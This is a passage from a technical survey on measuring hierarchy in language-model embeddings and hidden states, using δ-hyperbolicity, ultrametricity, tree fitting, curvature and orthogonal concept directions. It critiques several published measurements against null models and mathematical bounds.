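So L is at most √2 times M, and δ_rel is at most (2 − √2)/2, or about 0.293, a value reached by the four corners of a square. A δ_rel of 0.2 is therefore more than two thirds of the maximum, though it may look small.

### Choices that change the number

Some papers divide 2δ, rather than δ, by the diameter. *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) does so, while *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) uses δ. Doubling raises the ceilings to 1 and 0.586. When a paper's convention is unclear, a value above the undoubled ceiling suggests that it used 2δ. For example, *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports a relative hyperbolicity of 0.31 for one set of image features, which is impossible for δ divided by the diameter if the distances are Euclidean. The value is probably doubled, which would make it about 0.155 under the convention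 used here.

The maximum over sets of four points can also differ greatly from the mean. Yim and Gilbert (2024), in *Fitting trees to ℓ1-hyperbolic distances*, object that the maximum is the same for a single cycle as for a large tree with that cycle attached. They computed both the maximum and the mean for several networks, measuring distance as the number of links on the shortest path. The table combines their values with the diameters that Houedry and colleagues list for the same networks.

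| Network | Diameter | Maximum δ | Mean δ | Maximum δ / diameter | Mean δ / diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm neurons | 7 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.019 |
| Computer science PhDs | 28 | 6.5 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.018 |
| Airports | 12 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.015 |

The PhD network is almost three times as far from a tree as the airport network when measured by maximum δ, but the two are close when measured by the mean. The sources list a maximum δ of 11 and a diameter of 19 for a fourth network, the Cora citation graph. Since δ cannot exceed half the diameter, at least one of these figures must be wrong or follow another convention.

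When δ is taken as a maximum, it also depends on how many sets of four points are sampled. A thousand points contain about 41 billion such sets, so researchers draw a sample. The sample's maximum can only rise as more sets are drawn, so a study with fewer draws tends to report a lower δ for the same vectors, whereas the mean has no such bias. If one set in a million violates the condition badly, 10,000 draws have about a 1 per cent chance of including one.

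Houedry and colleagues tested sampling on the PhD network, whose exact δ is 6.5. They drew batches of points and examined every set of four within each batch. Batches of four points, which contain only one set each, gave estimates far from 6.5, while larger batches came close even when there were few of them. A batch of 32 points contains 35,960 sets. They also prove that their estimate is accurate for large random spaces whose distances are all drawn independently, but distances between vectors are not independent.

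### Which distance to use

Four vectors of length 1 that point north, east, south and west form a square, so their Euclidean δ_rel is 0.293. Their cosine distances are 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites, so their cosine δ_rel is 0.5. This is the maximum for cosine distance, even though cosine distance can break the triangle inequality. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the quadrilateral inequality gives L ≤ M + S.

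The choice of distance also determines which trees the vectors can match. Sinha, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings*, show that Euclidean distance cannot reproduce a star-shaped tree whose centre is also one of the points, however many dimensions the space has. Suppose "bird" is at distance 1 from "owl", "hawk" and "robin", which are at distance 2 from one another. "Bird" must then be the midpoint between "owl" and "hawk" and also between "owl" and "robin", so "hawk" and "robin" would have to be the same point.

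Squared Euclidean distance can reproduce this star. If "bird" is at the origin and the three species are one unit along three perpendicular axes, the squared distances are 1 from "bird" to each species and 2 between species, as the tree requires. The ordinary distances, 1 and √2, also form a tree metric, but of a slightly different tree, in which the three species meet at an unnamed fork and "bird" is connected to that fork by its own edge, about 0.29 long. A δ of 0 therefore does not show whether the general term is at the fork.

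Some researchers first map their vectors into hyperbolic space and measure δ there. *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) did this with vectors that represent objects in videos, and the scores indicated a more tree-like structure. The paper cautions that part of this trend may come from the target space, since spaces with stronger negative curvature are more tree-like to begin with.

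### One distant point can hide everything else

A square with sides of 1 is the least tree-like arrangement that Euclidean distance allows, with a δ of 0.41 and a δ_rel of 0.293. Adding a fifth point directly above its centre, 100 away from every corner, leaves the largest δ at 0.41 but increases the diameter to 100, so δ_rel falls to 0.004. Using the mean δ instead of the maximum does not help, because the mean is also divided by 100.

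Any outlier has this effect. By the triangle inequality, two of the sums that involve the outlier can differ by at most twice the diameter of the remaining points, so δ stays bounded as the outlier moves away, while the overall diameter keeps growing. Two tight clusters far apart also produce a low score. The score is correct in that a tree with one long edge describes the distances well, but it gives no information about structure within either cluster.

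In many transformer language models, a few tokens are outliers of this kind. Their hidden states contain a handful of entries, called massive activations, that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. Massive activations often occur at the first token of a text, and tend to appear after the early layers and fade near the final layers. A plot of δ_rel against depth could therefore dip in the middle layers even if the arrangement of all the other tokens stayed the same. Sampling adds noise, because a random 100 tokens from a text of 1,024 include the first token only about 10 per cent of the time.

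A simple check is to recompute δ_rel without the tokens that have the longest vectors. Scaling every vector to length 1 also limits their effect, since no two such vectors can be more than 2 apart, but it discards any information in the lengths. Another option, which *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs* recommends, is to scale the δ of each set of four points by that set's own diameter. The square then scores 0.293 regardless of what lies above it. Jonckheere, Lohsoonthorn and Ariaei (2011) develop several such scalings, and upper bounds for them, in *Scaled Gromov Four-Point Condition for Network Graph Curvature Computation*.

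### What δ guarantees about a fitted tree

A large δ rules out a good fit by any tree. If a tree reproduces every distance to within ε, each of the three sums changes by at most 2ε, and the gap between the two largest changes by at most 4ε. The gap is 2δ in the data and zero in a tree, so ε is at least δ/2. With a δ_rel of 0.2, at least one distance in any tree is wrong by 10 per cent of the diameter or more.

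A small δ guarantees much less. By a theorem of Gromov's, n points with hyperbolicity δ always have a tree that keeps all distances to a chosen base point exact, lengthens no distance, and shortens none by more than

2δ · log₂(n − 2).

For the altered four words, this allows an error of up to 1. With oak as the base point, Gromov's construction shortens the hawk–trout distance from 5 to 4, an error of exactly 1, and returns the original ultrametric. The method is single linkage applied to Gromov products instead of distances.

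The error the theorem allows grows logarithmically with the number of points. For 1,000 points and a δ_rel of 0.05, it is 2 × 0.05 × log₂(998), or almost one diameter. A tree that put the two most distant points almost in the same place would still meet this bound. The logarithmic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

Yim and Gilbert prove a similar result for averages and give an algorithm whose mean error is at most a multiple of the mean δ, but the multiple grows with the number of points. For the 452 roundworm neurons, the upper bound on the mean error is 158, although no two neurons are more than 7 links apart. The actual mean error was 0.90. Neither version of δ can therefore replace building a tree and measuring how far its path lengths are from the original distances.

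### Building a tree and reporting its errors

Neighbor joining, a standard method in evolutionary biology, builds a tree by merging two points at a time. It does not simply merge the closest pair, because a point on a long branch may be far even from its true neighbour. Instead, it chooses the pair with the lowest value of

(n − 2) · d(x, y) − R(x) − R(y),

where n is the number of points still to be joined and R(x) is the sum of the distances from x to all the others. It connects the chosen pair to a new node u, at distance ½(d(x, k) + d(y, k) − d(x, y)) from every other point k, and repeats the process with u in place of the pair.

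In the altered example, owl–hawk and trout–oak tie for the lowest value, −21. Joining owl and hawk first puts u 0.75 from owl, 1.25 from hawk, 3.5 from trout and 5 from oak. The remaining three points fit exactly, and hawk and trout are 4.75 apart in the finished tree. Four of the six distances are off by 0.25 and the other two are exact. Since δ/2 is also 0.25, no tree has a smaller maximum error.

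Sonthalia and Gilbert's TreeRep algorithm starts with three random points and the extra node r between them. It sorts every other point into one of seven zones, depending on which of this small tree's four nodes or three edges the point should attach to. It then repeats this inside each zone. If it starts with owl, hawk and trout, it attaches oak to the edge between r and trout. This puts owl–oak at 5.5 and hawk–oak at 6.5 instead of 6, so the maximum error is 0.5, twice that of neighbor joining. When δ is 0, TreeRep recovers the tree exactly.

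For other data, neither method has a guarantee on the total error. Chien and colleagues describe a weaker guarantee that both methods find the right branching pattern if the error in every distance is within half the length of the shortest edge. Outside that range, the methods can return edges of negative length, which Yim and Gilbert set to 0 before measuring errors.

DeltaZero, the method of Houedry and colleagues, first finds new distances that stay close to the originals but have a low δ, then builds a tree from them with Gromov's construction. The maximum in the definition of δ is hard to optimise, so DeltaZero replaces it with a smooth approximation, calculated on random batches, and lowers that approximation by gradient descent. After every step, it replaces each distance with the length of the shortest route through the other points to repair any violations of the triangle inequality.

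Houedry and colleagues compared the three methods on networks and on two biological data sets. The biological data are high-dimensional vectors, like hidden states, and the researchers used cosine distance for them.

| Data (diameter) | Error | Neighbor joining | TreeRep | DeltaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm neurons (7) | maximum | 2.97 | 5.90 | 1.87 |
| | mean | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Mouse brain cells (0.87) | maximum | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
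| | mean | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gut microbe samples (0.99) | maximum | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.70 |
| | mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

DeltaZero has the lowest maximum error in each case, and neighbor joining has the lowest mean error. For the gut samples, DeltaZero's mean error is four times that of neighbor joining. Part of DeltaZero's advantage in maximum error comes from tuning, because Houedry and colleagues selected its settings for each data set by that measure. DeltaZero is also slow, taking about 94 minutes for the 3,005 mouse cells, compared with three and a half minutes for neighbor joining. Even in its best tree for those cells, at least one distance is off by more than a quarter of the diameter.

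Distances that DeltaZero has adjusted are not evidence of a hierarchy. Houedry and colleagues ran it on random networks of five communities, with the same chance of a link between any two communities, and obtained a dendrogram with clearer, more balanced branches. The networks contained the five communities but no larger groups for those branches to represent.

We can judge whether an error is small by comparing it with the same method's error on data known to be close to a tree. Yim and Gilbert took a binary tree of 511 nodes and added 500 random links, choosing their lengths to keep δ low. Neighbor joining reproduced the distances in this network with a mean error of 0.04, against 0.30 for the roundworm network, even though paths in the worm network are at most 7 links long. Yim and Gilbert found similar contrasts for the other networks, all of which researchers often use as examples of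 tree-like data.

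## Distance measurements on language models, and what chance gives

Vectors with no structure can score almost perfectly on the tests for ultrametrics and tree metrics, because in high dimensions the distances between them are nearly equal. For example, if points in 4,096 dimensions have coordinates drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, the squared distance between two of them is a sum of 4,096 squared differences, each with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. The sum averages 8,192, and its standard deviation is only about 181 because the random variations largely cancel. The distance itself averages 90.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0, or about 1.1 per cent of the mean.

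Nearly every triangle among such points is therefore almost equilateral. The two longest sides differ by 0.8 per cent on average, and about 94 per cent of triangles pass Murtagh's angle test, which lets the two larger angles differ by up to 2 degrees. The points pass the four-point test just as easily, even though no group of them is nested inside another. Among 100 such points, the largest δ is about 3 and the diameter about 94, so δ_rel is roughly 0.03, compared with a maximum of 0.293 for Euclidean distances.

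These chance scores depend on the number of dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions instead of 4,096, the relative variation doubles to 2.2 per cent and δ_rel rises to about 0.06. Wider models could therefore score as more "tree-like" than narrower ones only because they have more dimensions. The cophenetic correlation avoids this problem because adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change it, but few studies of language models report it.

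### Noise, clusters and texts

Murtagh (2009), in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*, ran this experiment with his own coefficient. He generated 100 Gaussian points in spaces of different dimension and sampled 300 triangles from each. He repeated it with two clusters of 100 points, with means of 0 and 10 on every coordinate and standard deviations of 1. The table shows the share of triangles that passed, split into isosceles triangles with a short base and equilateral ones.

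| Dimensions | Noise: isosceles | Noise: equilateral | Noise: total | Two clusters: isosceles | Two clusters: equilateral | Two clusters: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The totals do not help distinguish the clusters from the noise. The noise has the higher total in every row, although the clusters are ten standard deviations apart on each coordinate. The split between equilateral and isosceles triangles is more informative. Three random points from two equal clusters all come from the same cluster a quarter of the time, and then form a nearly equilateral triangle. Otherwise two come from one cluster and one from the other, and they form an isosceles triangle with a short base. In the bottom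 row, the clusters are close to these proportions, at 0.22 and 0.74, while the noise has no isosceles triangles.

Less regular clusters score even lower. Murtagh placed four clusters at means of 0, 3, 5 and 8 with unequal spreads, and the total score at 20,000 dimensions was 0.58. A triangle with corners in three different clusters usually has three different side lengths, so it fails the ultrametric test. Data with real clusters can therefore score much lower than data with none.

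Murtagh takes the rise in ultrametricity with dimension to show that ultrametricity is pervasive in high-dimensional data. He considers it useful because it makes clusters easier to identify and neighbours faster to find. That may well be right for data analysis, but a test of whether training on text has given a model a taxonomy must first subtract the ultrametricity that any high-dimensional cloud of points would have.

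In his study of local ultrametricity, Murtagh found low values for actual texts. He described each text by how often it used each word, and computed a distance that gives rare words more weight. Correspondence analysis then turned these distances into Euclidean ones, in spaces of 48 to 384 dimensions. On 40,000 sampled triangles per collection, the ultrametricity coefficient was 0.11 for 209 tales by the Brothers Grimm, 0.12 for air accident reports, 0.14 for chapters of Jane Austen, 0.19 for dream reports by many people and 0.21 for passages of *Ulysses*. The highest value, 0.26, came from the dreams of a single person. Murtagh suggests that dreams and *Ulysses* score higher because their scenes and characters change often.

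The Grimm tales, which occupy 208 dimensions, score lower on ultrametricity than the roughly 0.36 expected from Gaussian noise in that many dimensions. This comparison is too crude to show that the tales are less ultrametric than chance, because Murtagh's noise spreads equally in all directions, unlike word counts.

### Anisotropy

Vectors from language models do not spread equally either. This unevenness is known as anisotropy, and it changes what chance gives. Suppose the variances of a Gaussian cloud along its principal axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Murtagh cites a condition under which its distances become equal as dimensions are added: the ratio Σλ² / (Σλ)² must approach zero. The inverse of this ratio works as an effective number of dimensions,

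D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

and distances then vary by about 1/√(2D) relative to their mean. If all 4,096 variances are equal, D is 4,096 and the variation is 1.1 per cent, as before. If one direction has 1,000 times the variance of the others, D falls to 26 and the variation rises to about 14 per cent. A single dominant direction is enough to undo most of the concentration.

Anisotropy can make structureless vectors look less tree-like than the simple Gaussian calculation predicts, but with cosine distance it can also make them look more tree-like. *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang, B B and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which token embeddings gathered in a narrow cone during training. Vectors in a cone share a large common component. If this component is three times as long as the typical deviation from it, any two otherwise unrelated vectors have a cosine of about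 0.9 and a cosine distance of about 0.1. Adding the same vector to every point changes cosine distances but not Euclidean distances, so two studies of the same embeddings may face different problems if they use different distances.

Yang and colleagues also mention work that found a few outlier dimensions whose values correlate with token frequency. A dominant direction that encodes frequency affects the distances among all words, including the distance between "owl" and "hawk", regardless of their meaning.

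### Which null model answers which worry

A null model is data that lacks the structure in question but is measured in the same way. No single null model can test every alternative explanation, so the choice depends on which explanation one suspects.

To test whether high dimension and anisotropy produce the score, the right comparison is Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance matrix as the real vectors, using as many points and as many triangles or sets of four as in the real data. If the real vectors form two tight clusters, the noise will be long in the direction that joins them but will fill in the space between, so a difference in scores can reveal the clusters. Extreme tokens can also cause a difference, because a hidden state with massive activations lies much further out than Gaussian noise of the same covariance would normally put any point, and can lower δ_rel. To rule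 out this cause, one has to remove those tokens from the real data or use noise that keeps the original vector lengths.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a tree found in the vectors is the right tree. The test keeps the vectors fixed and reassigns the words at random. This cannot change δ or any ultrametric score, but it shows how often a dendrogram would agree with WordNet by chance. For example, if a dendrogram joins owl with hawk, then trout, then oak, two of the 24 ways to assign the four words to its leaves give the same tree, because owl and hawk can swap places. Random labels would therefore produce a match one time in twelve, so four words are too few to rule out chance.

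Running the same texts through a network of the same design, with its weights still at their random starting values, shows how much of the measured structure comes from the architecture and the input. In such a network, two occurrences of "owl" begin with the same embedding, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it, so the hidden states of repeated words can stay close without any learning. This control adds little for the embeddings themselves, since untrained embeddings are usually independent random numbers.

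A convincing claim about visible hierarchy needs at least the first of these comparisons, and a claim about a learned taxonomy needs all three. Published distance measurements on language models rarely include them.

### Token embeddings that score like noise

Yang and colleagues made the best-known measurement. For each prompt in four sets of arithmetic problems, they computed δ from the Euclidean distances between token embeddings. They divided 2δ by the diameter, so their figures are twice as large as they would be under the convention used here.

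| Model | Reported range over the four sets | Halved: δ_rel |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.06–0.08 | 0.03–0.04 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.08–0.10 | 0.04–0.05 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.08–0.10 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.11–0.12 | 0.055–0.06 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the embeddings have significant tree-like properties. But 100 points of pure noise have a δ_rel of about 0.03 in 4,096 dimensions and about 0.06 in 1,024. All four models fall in the range that noise would produce with an effective dimension between 1,000 and 4,000, so the low values could arise without a tree. The embeddings may still contain one, because different arrangements of points can have the same δ_rel.

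The paper's baselines make the models' values look lower than they should. Yang and colleagues list 2δ values of 0.99 for a sphere, 0.62 for a random graph, 0.40 for the PubMed citation graph and 0 for a tree. Euclidean distances cannot give more than 0.586, so the sphere's 0.99 probably comes from distances measured along its surface, where four points evenly spaced around a great circle reach the maximum of 1. With straight-line distances in 4,096 dimensions, random points on a sphere behave almost exactly like Gaussian noise and would score about 0.06, the same as LLaMA3-8B on its lowest-scoring set. The graphs also use a different distance, the number of links on the shortest path.

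As a further check, Yang and colleagues generated random graphs of known hyperbolicity, used a small neural network to turn their nodes into vectors, and found a positive correlation between the hyperbolicity of the graphs and that of the vectors. This shows that the measure can respond to structure, but not whether it also gives low values when there is no structure, which matters more here.

Yang and colleagues also cite embedding length as evidence. Frequent function words such as "to" and "is" have short embeddings, and rarer words have longer ones. In LLaMA3-8B the mean length is 0.35 for the function words, 0.50 for general nouns such as "animal" and "fruit", and 0.57 for specific words such as "dog" and "apple". They compare this to a hierarchy with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out.

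Only the comparison between general and specific words bears on taxonomy, since "to" is not a hypernym of "dog". The two groups are weakly separated in two of the four models. In LLaMA-13B, the mean length is 1.494 for the general nouns and 1.501 for the specific words. In both LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-7B, the lengths of the specific words all fall within the range of the general ones. The general nouns are also about two to three times as common in the arithmetic problems as the specific words. Separating generality from frequency would require comparing pairs such as "animal" and "dog" matched for frequency. Yang and colleagues also present the power-law distribution of token frequencies as consistent with a hierarchy, but acknowledge that it does not by itself establish one.

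The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless describes the same combination of high hyperbolicity and frequency-ordered lengths as a sign of latent tree structure, and uses it to justify fine-tuning existing models in hyperbolic space. *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry*, by Yang, Feng and colleagues, extends the claim to hidden states. Hyperbolic fine-tuning may still be worthwhile. Yang, B B and colleagues report better results on arithmetic and commonsense reasoning with their method, HypLoRA, but they note that it introduces higher-order interactions between the numbers in a vector, which could help whether or not the embeddings form a tree.

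### Hidden-state values above the mathematical maximum

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* reports the largest set of measurements on hidden states. It covers ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: Llama models, Qwen2.5 models and a Qwen model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each model received the same 2,748 prompts: 500 mathematics problems, 164 programming tasks, 1,267 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and 817 questions that test truthfulness. For each prompt and layer, the researchers sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens and computed δ_rel from the Euclidean distances between their hidden states. This produced 818,904 measurements.

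The headline finding is a pattern over depth. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the medians are as follows.

| Prompts | Embedding layer | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Programming | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| Pronouns | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| Truthfulness | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

The formula printed in the paper cannot have produced any of these numbers. It is the usual δ_rel, which cannot exceed 0.293 for Euclidean distances or 0.5 for any metric, and even the lowest median in the table is 0.310. If the researchers used 2δ by mistake, the Euclidean limit would be 0.586, but the values for the middle layers and three of the four final values would still exceed it.

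It is hard to tell what the reported numbers measure without the code that produced them. Massive activations may be involved, since they change across the layers in a similar way. But a token far from the others should push a correctly computed δ_rel towards 0 in the middle layers, whereas the reported values go towards 1.

It is therefore only the paper's claim that hidden states are least tree-like in the middle layers and become more tree-like at the end. The paper suggests that the middle layers must represent word identity, syntax and context all at once, and that the final layers compress this into the information used for the next prediction. The measured value drops in the final layers for every combination of model and prompt type. Such a regular change presumably reflects something real about the hidden states, but because the statistic is unknown, there is no reason yet to call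 it tree-likeness.

The same goes for the comparisons between models. The paper reports that size has little effect. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the pooled median shifts by −0.029 for the base models and +0.035 for the mathematics models. Specialised training seems to have a much larger effect. On programming tasks, the final-layer median is 0.676 for the base Qwen2.5-7B and 0.438 for the version trained on code. The paper interprets this difference as evidence that learning to program makes a model's representations of code more tree-like.

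A robustness check repeats this comparison on code that the two models generated for 50 of the tasks. With all hidden states scaled to length 1, the coding model's median under Euclidean distance is 0.308 lower than the other model's. Correct values would lie between 0 and 0.293, so two of them could not differ by 0.308, and the check has the same fault as the main results. The paper also mentions a control with random weights for one architecture and two kinds of prompt, but gives no figures for it.

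*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* avoids the scoring problem by training Euclidean and hyperbolic probes on hidden states from logical reasoning problems. The hyperbolic probes kept their performance across all layers, while the Euclidean ones became much worse at the final layer of DeepSeek-R1, though not of Qwen2.5. However, a trained probe changes the distances, so this result is evidence about what a probe can recover, not about whether a tree is visible in the original hidden states.

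### Protein models and the effect of scale

Language models also exist for proteins, with amino acids in place of words, and one would expect any tree structure in their embeddings to come from evolution. In *Uncovering Hierarchical Structure in LLM Embeddings with δ-Hyperbolicity, Ultrametricity, and Neighbor Joining*, Chourasia, Ali and Patterson (2025) compared four such models, SeqVec, ESM-2, TAPE and ProtT5, on 186 proteins that may bind to DNA and two sets of about 900 short anticancer proteins. They conclude that ProtT5's embeddings are the most tree-like, and connect this with its better classification results.

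The first problem is that the printed algorithm reverses a subtraction when it computes δ. For points a, b and c seen from w, δ has to be at least min((a|b), (b|c)) − (a|c), where each bracket is a Gromov product. The distances between the original four words fit a tree exactly, and the products seen from oak are 5 for owl and hawk and 4 for the other two pairs. With owl as a, hawk as c and trout as b, the printed step gives 5 − 4 = 1 instead of 0. This is the length of the branch that separates the birds from the other two words. A longer inner branch therefore makes the score of an exact tree worse, while four equidistant points get a perfect 0.

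The measure can hardly be used to rank models, because it barely separates a sphere from hyperbolic space. Chourasia and colleagues ran a control on artificial data that should have exposed this problem. Random points on a sphere, which should score badly, averaged 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.19. Random points in a hyperbolic disc, which should score well, averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.33. A densely connected random graph scored 0.31.

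The second problem is that the scores depend on the units, because nobody divided them by the size of the cloud. ProtT5 has the lowest average δ under Euclidean distance in all three data sets, and the highest under the Poincaré distance, a hyperbolic distance between points inside a ball. The paper's own figures make it possible to correct for this. As a third measure of tree-likeness it reports the average size of the values that neighbor joining uses to choose a pair,

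(n − 2) · d(x, y) − R(x) − R(y).

If m is the mean distance between points, then R averages (n − 1)m, and the whole expression averages (n − 2)m − 2(n − 1)m = −nm. The triangle inequality makes every one of these values negative or zero, so their average size is exactly n times the mean distance. It contains no information about trees, but dividing it by n gives the mean distance, and dividing δ by that removes the units. For the 901 lung cancer proteins, this gives:

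| Model | Mean δ, Euclidean | Mean δ, Poincaré | Euclidean δ / mean distance | Poincaré δ / mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqVec | 0.590 | 0.0026 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| ESM-2 | 1.090 | 0.0016 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| TAPE | 0.594 | 0.0040 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| ProtT5 | 0.101 | 0.0305 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The disagreement between the two distances disappears almost completely, because it came from a difference in scale rather than geometry. ProtT5 also loses first place to SeqVec, which the paper describes as the furthest from a tree. On the DNA-binding proteins, ProtT5 stays lowest, but its Euclidean advantage over SeqVec shrinks from 39-fold to less than twofold. Because the printed δ step is faulty, even the corrected ranking may not reflect tree-likeness.

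### Negative curvature in token embeddings

Another line of evidence uses curvature. Negatively curved spaces can hold large trees with little distortion, so negative curvature among token embeddings might suggest that they are arranged like one. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, estimated it for GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B by counting how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. In a curved space of dimension n, the volume of a small ball is approximately

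v = K rⁿ (1 − Ric · r² / (6(n + 2))),

where K is a constant and Ric is the scalar curvature. If Ric is negative, the volume grows faster than rⁿ. Robinson and colleagues used the number of tokens as a substitute for volume, fitted a straight line to its logarithm against log r to get n, and derived the curvature from what the line left unexplained.

| Model | Median dimension | Median curvature |
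|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 498 | −63 |
| Llemma-7B | 10.5 | −169 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6 | −5,036 |

These values are for tokens that contain no digits. They can't be compared across models, because doubling the length of every vector divides the curvature by four. Mistral's very large value may be due mostly to its short embeddings.

A more serious difficulty is that a count of tokens measures volume only if the tokens are spread evenly, which Robinson and colleagues assume. Suppose tokens lie on a flat plane and become more crowded with distance r from "owl", with a density of 1 + r². The number within distance r is then πr²(1 + r²/2). With n = 2, the formula gives a curvature of −12, although the plane's curvature is zero. A similar effect could falsely suggest negative curvature around a rare word at the sparse edge of a flat cloud, since there are more tokens towards the middle.

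Robinson and colleagues checked their method on circles, spheres and discs, all of one or two dimensions. On a flat disc of radius ½, where the true curvature is 0, the middle half of the estimates ran from −65 to 117. The median for GPT-2 falls inside that range, though the comparison is rough because GPT-2's dimension is much higher. In Llemma, the nearest 100 or so tokens to each plotted token were all at the same distance from it. Robinson and colleagues say this may have been caused by rounding of the coordinates, and they left these neighbours out of the fit. Running the same estimator on Gaussian noise with the covariance of the real embeddings would show how much of the curvature comes from uneven density.

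Even a correct estimate of negative scalar curvature would not show that the structure is a tree. Scalar curvature combines the curvatures of all the two-dimensional directions at a point, so it can be negative even when some of those directions are flat. For example, the product of two hyperbolic planes is a four-dimensional space with negative scalar curvature everywhere, but it also contains entire flat planes. These contain squares of every size, so the space is not δ-hyperbolic for any finite δ.

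## Taxonomies as directions at right angles

Since a taxonomy may have little effect on the distances between a model's vectors, Park and colleagues looked for it in directions instead. They give each concept its own vector and argue that, in whitened coordinates, the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" must be at right angles to the vector for "animal". Their argument covers only the final layer's state and the unembeddings.

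### Why the angle should be a right angle

The argument starts with sets of tokens. The set for "bird" contains the tokens that name birds, such as "owl" and "hawk". "Bird" lies below "animal" in the hierarchy because every token in its set is also in the set for "animal".

Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by its effect on predictions. Adding the vector ℓ_animal to the final state must make animal words more probable relative to non-animal words. It must not change the odds between two animal words, such as "owl" and "trout", or between two non-animal words, such as "oak" and "chair". A vector that changed those odds would be a mixture of "animal" and some other concept.

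Because scores are dot products, adding ℓ to the state changes the log-odds of word y₁ against word y₀ by

ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)),

where g(y) is the whitened unembedding of y. This must be 0 for any two animal words, so ℓ_animal has the same product with all of them. It also has the same, smaller product with all other words, and a shift of the origin turns that product into 0. "Owl" is then exactly as much an animal as "trout". The length of ℓ_animal is set by a convention: every animal word projects onto the vector's tip, which makes the product equal to |ℓ_animal|².

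The right angles so far are between a concept vector and differences between words. Comparing two concept vectors also requires assuming that the vector that changes a concept is parallel to the difference between words that differ in that concept. For example, the vector that makes "queen" more probable than "king" must be parallel to g("queen") − g("king"). Park, Choe and Veitch argued in 2023 that this holds in suitable coordinates, which they estimate by whitening.

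Now take ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal. Its product is higher for birds than for other animals, and 0 for everything that is not an animal. Park and colleagues treat it as the vector for choosing a bird over another animal, although adding it also changes the odds of each animal against each plant. That choice lies below "animal", so ℓ_animal must not affect it:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The same equation holds for "fish". Subtracting the "bird" equation from it gives ℓ_animal · (ℓ_fish − ℓ_bird) = 0, so an edit that turns a bird into a fish doesn't change the "animal" component. Park and colleagues also prove that successive steps down the tree, such as animal to bird and bird to owl, are at right angles to each other.

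### Categories as polytopes

A category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, is represented as a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the concept vectors. Three values normally form a triangle, and four a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove that the corners do not collapse into fewer dimensions if the model can produce every possible mix of probabilities over the values. If the three vectors lay on one line, any movement along it that changed the probability of "fish" would also change the odds between "bird" and "mammal".

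The theory predicts that this triangle is at right angles to ℓ_animal. It also predicts that if we project all the words onto the plane of the triangle, the words for each class will fall on a single point, and all words outside the category will fall at the origin. Park notes in a later comment that the words are slightly dispersed in practice.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. They used Gemma 2B, whose unembeddings have 2,048 dimensions, and repeated the noun analysis with Llama 3 8B. When a concept had several hypernyms, they kept one.

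Their estimator is a form of linear discriminant analysis. For a concept w, it takes the mean E(g_w) and covariance Cov(g_w) of the whitened vectors of its words, and computes the direction

Cov(g_w)† E(g_w),

where † marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when none exists. This favours directions in which the concept's words agree. The length of ℓ_w is the projection of the mean onto that direction. A plain mean also works, but the words' projections onto it vary more.

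For the first check, Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70 per cent of a concept's words and projected the remaining 30 per cent onto it. They scaled the projections so that the theory predicts 1 for the concept's own words and 0 for others. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they randomly shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out words also scored about 0. Words in a WordNet category therefore share a direction, unlike words grouped at random.

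To test for right angles, Park and colleagues measured the cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent. It was close to 0 for most noun concepts in both models. In Gemma, it was not close to 0 when they centred the unembeddings without whitening them, so the result depends on the choice of coordinates.

They also calculated the effect of adding a vector such as ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant, scaled to length 1, to the final state. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds over all pairs of words.

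| Edit | Change in the edited concept | Choice below it | Change in that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

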